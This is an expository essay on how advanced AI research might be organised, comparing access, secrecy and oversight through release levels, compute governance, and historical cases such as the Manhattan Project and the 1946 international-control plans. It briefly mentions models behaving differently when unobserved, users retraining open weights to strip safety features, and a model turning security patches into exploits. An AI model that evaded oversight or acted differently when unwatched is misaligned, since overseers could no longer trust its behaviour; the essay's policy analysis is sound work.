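# Controlled and open institutions for advanced AI research: access, secrecy and oversight

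## Two ways to organise advanced AI research

Advanced AI research means building and studying the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A frontier model is about as capable as the best models of its time. Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading ones. Governments, universities and international bodies have also set up or planned AI institutions, often with older scientific projects in mind. Whoever runs such an institution has to decide who may use its systems and how much to tell outsiders. Someone else may or may not have the power to overrule those decisions.

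The control approach treats advanced AI as a dangerous capability. If one careless or hostile user could do serious and lasting harm, access should be the exception, and anyone who wants it should have to justify it. The approach also requires secrecy about methods, because a rival who knew them could build the system without needing permission to use the original. Oversight becomes more important because a few people hold a great deal of power, and harder because only those who share the secret can judge how they use it.

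Supporters of the sharing approach see the technology as a research tool, like a telescope or a statistics package. They expect most users to do something harmless or useful with it, including things its designers never thought of, so they think access should be the default and restrictions should require justification. Researchers publish by default so that others can repeat and correct the work. Outside users then do much of the checking by testing the system themselves. However, they usually cannot force the developer to change anything, and once copies have spread widely, no single developer could change them all.

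Real proposals mix control and sharing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches an organisation that would set safety standards and might one day monitor large data centres. It also sketches a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would share advanced models with countries that cannot afford to build them. States might earn membership of the Collaborative by accepting the safety rules.

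### Access, secrecy and oversight

Access means who may use, study, modify or copy a system, and on what conditions. It also depends on the resources and skills people need to use the system, which *Beyond Release* (2025) separates from the decision to release it. A university that is allowed to download a very large model gains little if it has no machines to run it. But a closed model with a simple chat window can be used by people who could never have installed it, including malicious ones.

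Secrecy is what an institution withholds from outsiders, whether that is the model, the methods, the results or the rules. Oversight is checking by people who do not run the project and who can demand information or changes. Someone who reads a company's safety report but cannot ask the company follow-up questions is well informed but has no oversight of the company.

### What an institution can close or open

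"Open" and "closed" are too coarse for most real decisions. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as a vector, a set of separate dimensions that each come in degrees. For an AI project the main ones are these:

- Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model, and can also alter it.
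- Code, the programs that train the model and run it.
- Training methods and data: the recipe, the settings and the material the model learned from.
- Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models.
- Research results, meaning what people discover about the model or with its help.
- Findings about risk, such as tests of what the model could do in the wrong hands, or of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is watching.
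- The rules of access: who qualifies, for which uses, and who decides.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished three things a developer can release: access to the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, such as evaluation results and information about training data, and components that help them rebuild it, such as training code and settings. Training data serves both purposes, but a developer can still publish a good deal about risk without giving outsiders everything they need to rebuild the model. Bostrom judged that openness about safety measures and goals looks good on most views of the future, while openness about source code and scientific advances could tighten a race between developers.

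Unlike the rest of the list, compute is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of electricity, and only a few firms dominate key stages of chip production. Outsiders can therefore detect large projects, and suppliers can refuse to serve them. Compute also suits the sharing approach, because a government that wants more people to do AI research can give them time on its machines.

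### The steps from secrecy to release

Solaiman sorted ways of releasing a system into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table runs in the same direction but has separate rows for internal use and for trusted partners, meaning organisations that receive a restricted model before, or instead of, the public.

| Step | Who gets in | What the owner can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | A small group; outsiders do not know the model exists | Everything, unless someone leaks or steals it |
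| Internal use only | Staff, perhaps with a few outside experts | Everything, on the same condition |
| Trusted partners | Chosen organisations | Future use, if the owner runs the model; very little, if partners hold copies |
| Structured access | Users who meet the owner's conditions | Future use |
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run the model | Nothing that people have already downloaded |
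| Full release | Anyone, with code, data and documentation as well | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

A company can use a model it has not released to design experiments and write code for the next one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that companies may keep their most capable systems to themselves partly because the advantage this gives them over competitors is too valuable to give up. Some internal models reach the public later and others never do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that governance of this stage was apparently absent.

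Structured access means letting people use a model through a service its owner controls, without giving them the weights. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, based the idea on the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and inspect and a tool that they can use, so its owner can keep the file private while letting others use the tool.

One alternative is to publish some parts of the software and hold back others, but this went badly in Shevlane's example. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code for generating replies. Users could either go without replies or find substitute code online and get the full system, so holding back the code could not block harmful uses while allowing good ones. OpenAI instead ran its GPT-3 models on its own servers. It allowed uses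 such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive cases such as social media posts one by one. It could also watch for violations and block the users responsible.

An owner who hosts a model can later change the rules for using it, but loses that control after publishing the weights, when users can also strip out the safety features by retraining their copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through a paid service and promised the weights by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). In the meantime, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model or added conditions.

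The earlier steps are harder to reverse than they look. According to Solaiman, Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Users of a hosted model can also train an imitation on its outputs, and no owner can recall a published method or an answer that a user has saved.

An institution can nearly always open up later but can rarely close again, which is a reason for caution when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. In the meantime, though, outside researchers learn less. Solaiman noted that hosted access limits what they can examine, while downloadable models allow more robust research. If the danger turns out to be small, the delay will have prevented very little harm.

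### One system as weapon and as tool

A technology is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Shevlane added that AI is dual-use at a second level, because people can modify a system designed only for good purposes to serve bad ones.

An AI model that finds security flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or help defenders fix them. Ho and colleagues list cyberweapons that scan code for vulnerabilities among the dangers of advanced AI, and AI that repairs vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure among the benefits of a shared international project. They acknowledge that a system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI may itself carry an exceptional risk of misuse.

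There is evidence for both readings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. However, *Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reported that the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

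Designers who favour control want a few trusted defenders to have the model first, because flaws take time to repair after they are discovered. Those who favour sharing want everyone who maintains software to have it, since many maintainers are volunteers whom no list of partners would include. The two sides can agree completely about what the model does and still disagree about how fast defenders repair flaws compared with how fast attackers exploit them, and about whether attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Restricting access gives the trusted defenders a useful head start for as long as attackers cannot get a similar model. Once attackers can, the restriction mostly handicaps the defenders who obey it.

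### How the three questions come apart

It is tempting to treat access, secrecy and oversight as one dial. An institution can be strict on one and relaxed on another.

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project that would admit few people but publish its safety findings for the whole world. Because the project would need access to the leading companies' models, they suggest restricting membership and keeping sensitive information in separate compartments. Member states would keep or license the innovations with commercial value.

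Companies already restrict access to models while publishing rules and risk findings about them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report that it had an internal "Model 2" stronger than its Claude Mythos 5. Outsiders learned that the model existed but still could not use it. Such disclosure reduces secrecy without widening access, and it adds oversight only if somebody can act on the information.

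Wide access does not provide oversight either. Shevlane borrowed a distinction from legal theory between freedom and power. People who download a model are free to use it as they like, but they gain no power over how anyone else uses it or what the developer builds next. "Democratising" AI can mean giving many people the technology or giving many people a say in it. The first can undermine the second, because a community cannot enforce shared rules on copies it does not control.

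The reverse, narrow access with strong outside checks, is also possible. Shevlane suggested that governments could set standards for who gets which capabilities and require developers to let external researchers test their models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators, rather than developers, run the tiers of access. Either plan would keep the weights secret but take some decisions away from the company that owns them.

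### The position in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates who are cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). These people said that staff disagree over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic mathematician has used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company can also take a middle course and release a model only to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. Good open-weight models are some months behind the public frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the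 gap at about three months on 3 December, and Epoch AI puts the average since January at four. Raschka compared only models that the public can use, so open-weight models are probably further behind the companies' best internal systems.

### Four questions for every case

A wartime weapons laboratory, a particle physics centre and an AI company have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

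- Who gets in? This covers members, staff and users, the conditions they must meet, and the person or body that decides.
- What does the institution withhold, and from whom? A project may hide its methods from rivals, its results from the public, or its purpose from its own workers.
- Who checks the people in charge, and can those who check demand information or changes?
- What happened? Where a project exists only on paper, the question becomes what one could reasonably expect, given its incentives and the record of similar institutions.

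## The Manhattan Project and the calls to repeat it for AI

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who want a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) often name the Manhattan Project as their model. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein used the project's personnel records to work out its size. It employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Turnover was so high that about half a million people, or roughly one American in 250, had worked on it by the end of the war. It cost $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the country spent on the war. Most of the workers built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced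 the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand workers at most.

### Scientists begin the secrecy

Physicists started keeping secrets before the government asked them to. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus, and within months scientists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, feared that Germany would build one first, and from February 1939 he urged colleagues to stop publishing on the subject. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, this failed at first, partly because of poor communication with the leading French group and partly because some Americans saw no need for it. In April 1940 an admiral told the scientists that they could censor themselves as they saw fit, but the government would do nothing.

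Two months later the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on nuclear fission before publication. It sent sensitive papers to only a few researchers. Journals would print them later with the original date, so the authors kept the credit.

One paper that the scientists held back showed that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. German scientists had got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is probably the best evidence that secrecy helped, and withholding the paper did little harm. It is harder to say how much difference it made. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after advisers estimated that a bomb would take three or four years. The right figure for graphite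 might have shortened that estimate, but Germany was also short of raw materials and labour.

### Compartments, and the exception at Los Alamos

Compartmentalisation means giving workers only the information they need for their own tasks. Quist traces it to the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that scientists ran from 1940, although scientists later blamed the army for it. The committee wanted to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. Its secretary later judged such rigid rules unnecessary, but thought they had probably made the armed forces more willing to share information.

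President Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" when he approved the project in March 1942. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data*, a collection of papers behind a 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the secret's existence. The army took over that June, and General Leslie Groves, who soon took command, strictly enforced the compartments. Staff divided orders for raw materials among many suppliers and sometimes had equipment made in one place and assembled in another. Groves also used the compartments to keep scientists focused. He told a hearing in 1954 that leading scientists who saw the whole project would have been "frittering from one thing to another".

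Los Alamos had looser rules. The army put the laboratory in a remote place because universities seemed too hard to seal off, and the isolation allowed more conversation inside. In a June 1943 memo, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a middle course between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and the compartmentalization Groves wanted.

Szilard told the Senate in December 1945 that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb. He said it had kept American scientists from realising, in autumn 1940, that they could produce enough of the right kind of uranium. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked this out and told the US government in mid-1941. Szilard thought that without the delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. This was a guess by a committed critic of compartmentalisation, and he also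 blamed slow officials for losing at least a year.

The Navy had been developing another way to enrich uranium. Groves knew of its pilot plant by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not use the method until 1944. Szilard testified that at least two scientists had to break the rules to bring it to Oppenheimer's attention. An army representative estimated that the resulting plant shortened the war by one week.

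Compartmentalization also hindered safety. The chemist Harold Urey testified that workers handling enriched uranium at Oak Ridge learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a Los Alamos scientist happened to visit. Quist doubts that the danger was real, since the plant's staff had allowed for the risk and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Even so, workers should not have to rely on a chance visit for advice about a possible nuclear accident.

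### Who found out

Groves's security force tapped phones and opened letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein notes in *Why spy?* (2015). Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. The Soviets tested their own bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Wellerstein said in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used the stolen data from Fuchs to coordinate their research, to check their results and as a goal to aim for. They still had to build the industry, and estimates put the Soviet workforce at around 600,000. Wellerstein doubts that secrecy has decided which countries got nuclear weapons, and thinks the best argument for secrecy is that it may slow a country down and leave more time for diplomacy. That argument is plausible but hard to prove.

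Specialists in the United States guessed the project's purpose. Oppenheimer said after the war that practically every physicist in the country had known what Los Alamos was for, and had kept quiet out of patriotism. In early 1945, visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee and told alarmed security officers that any technical person could have deduced what it was.

Members of Congress had much less information. In 1944 the administration needed $800 million for the bomb, and congressional leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the phrase "expediting production". Only seven or eight lawmakers knew, as the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explained in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Before that, officials had taken money that Congress had approved for other things. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, grew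 suspicious but backed off when the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked for his trust. Representative Albert Engel threatened to fight the budget and go public, but Stimson still refused to explain. Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge, after Truman had become president.

Wellerstein's documents suggest why the project's leaders were so wary of Congress. Congress could have stopped the project by cutting its funding or forcing a debate, while German knowledge of it probably could not have. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, later wrote that secrecy had been "essential to avoid interference". The project's leaders kept it secret from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. This secrecy left the president and a handful of officials to oversee a $2 billion weapons project.

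### How the project contained dissent

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned in a secret memo of July 1944 that continued secrecy was a mistake and that only openness between nations could prevent a nuclear arms race. He met Roosevelt and Churchill but did not persuade either of them.

In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb on uninhabited land first and warned that the American monopoly would last only a few years. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the War Department that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. In July Szilard and about 70 colleagues petitioned Truman to make the decision personally and to use the bomb only if Japan had heard the surrender terms and refused them. The petition went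 up through the army, where Groves held it until August, and it apparently never reached Truman.

These people could object inside the project, but secrecy stopped them from appealing to anyone outside, and the officials they disagreed with controlled how far their papers travelled. More openness might not have changed the outcome, since Bohr reached the two most important listeners and failed to persuade them. But Congress and the press could not debate the arguments before the army dropped the bombs. The physicist Edward Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition because he felt that scientists had no special right to decide how the military used the weapon. In his letter explaining the refusal, he wrote that the one cause worth fighting for was lifting the secrecy about the broad issues.

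### Secret from the moment it exists

Six days after Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that gave away no important secrets. Congress then had to decide what would remain secret in peacetime. An early draft of the law would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Lawmakers found that they could not separate the two, so they restricted almost everything.

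The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* handed the project to a civilian commission. "Restricted data" under the Act meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who passed on such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also barred exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. An American plan of the same year aimed to provide those safeguards by putting dangerous nuclear work under international ownership.

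Restricted data is "born classified", as officials put it, meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. The rule also covers private work, so researchers could in principle discover something they had no right to possess, as Quist points out. In 1950 the commission had *Scientific American* delete several sentences about the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order against an article on the same subject in *The Progressive*, then dropped the case when others published much the same information. The government was still using this power in 2001, when it classified privately developed work on enriching uranium with lasers. A similar law for AI could cover university and company research that the government had neither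 funded nor known about.

Congress relaxed the system in 1954, mostly because American industry wanted to build power reactors, but the rule itself survived. Wellerstein found that about three people had probably drafted the original clause, and thinks later generations should feel free to reconsider it. Keeping any single fact secret usually looks sensible, because releasing it would bring little benefit and might help a terrorist. But Wellerstein argues that all these secrets together made the public used to leaving nuclear policy to insiders, which helped the American stockpile grow as large as it did.

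### The case for an AGI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, made the best-known case for a modern Manhattan Project in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their work.

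Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than any human, which he expects to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. Most of his plan depends on this prediction. If AI turns out to be useful to armies only in the way that electricity is, the case for putting it under military-style control mostly disappears.

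**Companies cannot keep their AI research safe from spies.** The "Situational Awareness" essays warned that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios (*Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up such a project, judged that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading US labs already. This claim is very hard for outsiders to verify.

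The case for secrecy is in one way stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that most secrets are worth little without the skills and factories to use them, but that the code of a computer virus is itself the finished technology. Model weights are much closer to the virus, because a thief who can run them does not have to pay for training.

**No chief executive should command superintelligence.** Aschenbrenner compares leaving superintelligence to a company with giving its boss the nuclear button, and would rather rely on elections, courts and an army that refuses illegal orders. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticizes nuclear analogies but also worries about a few company heads making decisions that could harm millions. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, as Gibbons points out, so moving the decision to the state does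 not guarantee that more than one person makes it. Gibbons adds that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president having this power.

**Competing companies will cut corners on safety.** The project could use part of its lead to take time to solve safety problems, while rival firms would find it hard to agree on such a delay. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow in a crisis that changed every week, but admits he isn't very confident that a government would handle it well.

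**The democracies need to win the race to superintelligence and then set terms.** Allies would pool their resources, as Britain and the United States did for the bomb. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted safety rules.

Aschenbrenner would not copy everything about the Manhattan Project. He thinks the government could work with the labs without nationalising them, as it does with the aircraft maker Boeing. Congress would have to approve the money, and in a footnote he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since it would be a mistake to repeat the 1940s secrecy towards Congress. Companies could develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed.

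In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal its top recommendation, calling for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as the technology news site MeriTalk reported. The commission's specific steps were narrower than the name suggests. It wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a Pentagon order giving the industry priority access to supplies. This would have copied the Manhattan Project's budget and urgency, but not its compartmentalisation of information.

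### What has happened since

The US government has been readier to invoke the Manhattan Project than to repeat it for AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and the Energy Department has posted that AI is "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House says the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. The site gives most prominence to the Genesis Mission, a programme that works with companies and universities to apply AI to science. In October 2026 President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

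None of this has created the merged, guarded project that Aschenbrenner described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still build their models separately, and their executives still decide what to release. He forecast a government project by 2028, so the forecast may still come true.

Some people who share Aschenbrenner's expectations about superintelligence have reached the opposite conclusion about secrecy. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, starts from the view that a race between companies would end in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In the scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

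### Objections and replies

When Groves took command, hardly anyone outside a few laboratories knew how to build an atomic bomb. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Lawfare, 2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, formerly the Pentagon's chief AI officer, argue that it is far too late to keep AI secret in the same way. They say that knowledge of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has spread irreversibly since 2017, and that trying to contain it would mostly hold back American research.

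Aschenbrenner replies that the published basics are no longer enough, because the labs now keep their best methods secret. He also expected training costs to leave only two or three leading players, and openly released models to lag a couple of years behind. The first point is fair, but the lag has turned out much shorter. By the estimates in the previous section, open-weight models trail the best public ones by three or four months, and probably trail the companies' internal systems by somewhat more. A secret project would therefore protect a lead of months, unless better security made it longer. That lead would still matter a great deal to people who think a few months could decide a war.

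Companies also hold most of the expertise. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the private sector has the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment, so governments have lost the chance to monopolise the technology. Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI can answer that the original also relied heavily on private contractors, and that a joint venture would leave the researchers where they are. But unlike the contractors of 1942, today's AI companies already have a business to protect, and their customers and investors would presumably want compensation if the government took the best models off the market.

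The objection about critics seems to me the hardest to answer. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent while the supposed race with Germany kept them working, even though the German threat had largely faded. Aschenbrenner trusts constitutional checks that have lasted for centuries, but the same checks existed in 1944, and officials got around them with a vague budget line and a few private meetings. Senate confirmation would help, but senators could not judge whether a race was real, or whether a model was safe, if the project controlled all the evidence.

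### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell still want the government to spend on a very large scale. Their model is Apollo, the programme that landed astronauts on the Moon. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was public and civilian. It trained engineers, partly through scholarships, and produced technology that both industry and the armed forces could use.

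An Apollo-style AI programme would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural advisers once helped farmers with new methods. It would pay for uses in health care and education, technical approaches that companies neglect, safety research, shared data and new power stations. Chessen and Martell think public trust would decide whether people used any of it. They point to American nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in 70 years but is still associated with the bomb. A secret military AI project could give AI a similar reputation. They also fear that it would push China into a militarised race that the United States might lose, because China can build power stations and data centres quickly.

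Apollo is a less peaceful precedent than they suggest, since it was also a race against a rival superpower. It had one goal that anyone could check, whereas their programme has at least seven. They do not want everything open. They describe the most expensive models as national assets that need protection from theft, so they largely agree with Aschenbrenner on guarding the weights.

The underlying disagreement is about what AGI will be. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that wins simply by existing, and expect a general-purpose technology whose benefits go to the country that uses it most widely. If they are right, wartime secrecy would slow the widespread use that makes a country strong. But if AGI does turn out to be a system that could decide a war, their programme offers little guidance on who should command it.

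## The 1946 plan to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and called for international control. The following January the US secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out what controls would be needed. Its members included General Groves. The committee left the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and dam agency. The other four were Oppenheimer and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

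*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own and run all nuclear work that could lead to a bomb, and countries, companies and universities would be free to do the rest. The plan therefore applied the control approach and the sharing approach to different parts of one technology.

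### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously abandoned their initial idea, which was for countries to promise not to build bombs and for inspectors to check that they kept the promise. Civilian nuclear programmes and bomb programmes share most of their steps, and a reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium. Inspectors at a legal plant would therefore have to work out what its owners meant to do with the product.

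This would take a great many inspectors; one estimate was 300 for a single uranium diffusion plant. They would have to keep track of scientists, and probably students, as well as instruments and accounts, and they would see industrial secrets. The consultants doubted that able people would want the job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task", and expected it to attract the sort of men who had joined Prohibition squads.

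Inspection could also worsen the rivalry it was meant to contain. Every visit would cast doubt on a government's good faith in front of its own citizens, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own. Barnard and colleagues still considered inspection vital, and they wanted to make the job small enough for inspectors to do.

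### Dangerous and safe work

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any of three problems for a bomb-maker: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, or building the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is an early step in making a bomb.

| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
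| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | Dangerous | Produces the explosive |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Diverting the fuel to make a few bombs would take two or three years |
| Small research reactors using denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, in an unsuitable form |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Safe | No use to a bomb-maker |

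Denatured fuel contains an added substance that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Removing the substance would take a complex plant and considerable skill. The safe reactors would depend on the dangerous ones for their fuel, so the consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would have to stay under the authority's control.

This sorting would make the inspectors' job much easier. If the authority alone could legally mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. Inspectors would not have to judge motives, and other countries would get an early, clear warning.

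The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that control would be vastly more difficult if bombs could be made from clay or iron. They also believed that rich uranium deposits were confined to a few kinds of terrain, but they were too confident. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, notes that uranium later turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. Denaturing soon looked doubtful as well. According to a Department of State press notice, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the public raised so many questions about it that by early April Groves had convened the project's leading scientists to assess how much safety it offered.

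The consultants expected the line between dangerous and safe work to move. They wanted the authority to review it constantly, and thought an agency that could not do so would not deserve confidence.

### Why the inspectors had to be researchers

The consultants wanted the authority to lead the world in nuclear research, including research on explosives, which nobody else would be allowed to do. Nuclear technology was changing quickly, and a pure police force would soon know less than the people it was policing. Its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The authority also needed to be the first to find out if a new material would work in a bomb.

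Research would also help the authority recruit, since good scientists would join an organisation that developed reactors and cancer treatments. It would also make inspections less hostile. A country that leased fuel from the authority would receive visits from engineers who knew more about reactors than its own staff and could fix problems during the inspection. If the authority suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court of Justice and ask for access.

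The authority could not have defended its plants against a host country's army. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs. They suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the authority much as committees of Congress oversee federal agencies.

The United States would give up its secrets in stages, with the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just for the negotiations might cut up to a year from the five a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb. The committee accepted this risk because it did not believe the American monopoly could last.

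### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June 1946, kept the authority, its research and the division between dangerous and safe work. It added penalties, fixed in advance, for countries that built bombs, seized the authority's plants or obstructed its work. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a violator.

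Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the penalties when Baruch's team consulted them. According to Wu, they thought such penalties were politically unworkable at the time, and said the plan could offer a warning but never complete security. The consultants expected about a year to pass between the seizure of a plant and a serious threat. Baruch thought it might be as little as three months, too short for a debate in the Security Council.

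Baruch's reasoning made sense if one assumed there would be a treaty, because a rule is weak if the strongest countries can break it without punishment. But the United States had insisted on a veto when the UN was founded, because it would not let others send American troops into battle. He was now asking the Soviet Union, which could expect to lose most UN votes, to give up the same protection.

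Baruch also weakened the idea of ownership. Mining companies had lobbied him, and his colleagues disliked the threat to private enterprise. He therefore proposed that the authority hold "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vaguer term that left room for national and private mines. This made inspection more important again, which the consultants had tried to avoid.

### The Soviet answer

Five days later the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of signing the agreement. Committees would then work out how to check compliance. Gromyko rejected any change to the veto, and later called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the authority interfere in a country's internal affairs.

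Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so under the Soviet plan it would have disarmed before inspections existed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Wu points out that the Americans never specified the conditions for giving up their bombs, and that they tested one at Bikini Atoll less than a month after the talks opened.

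The UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

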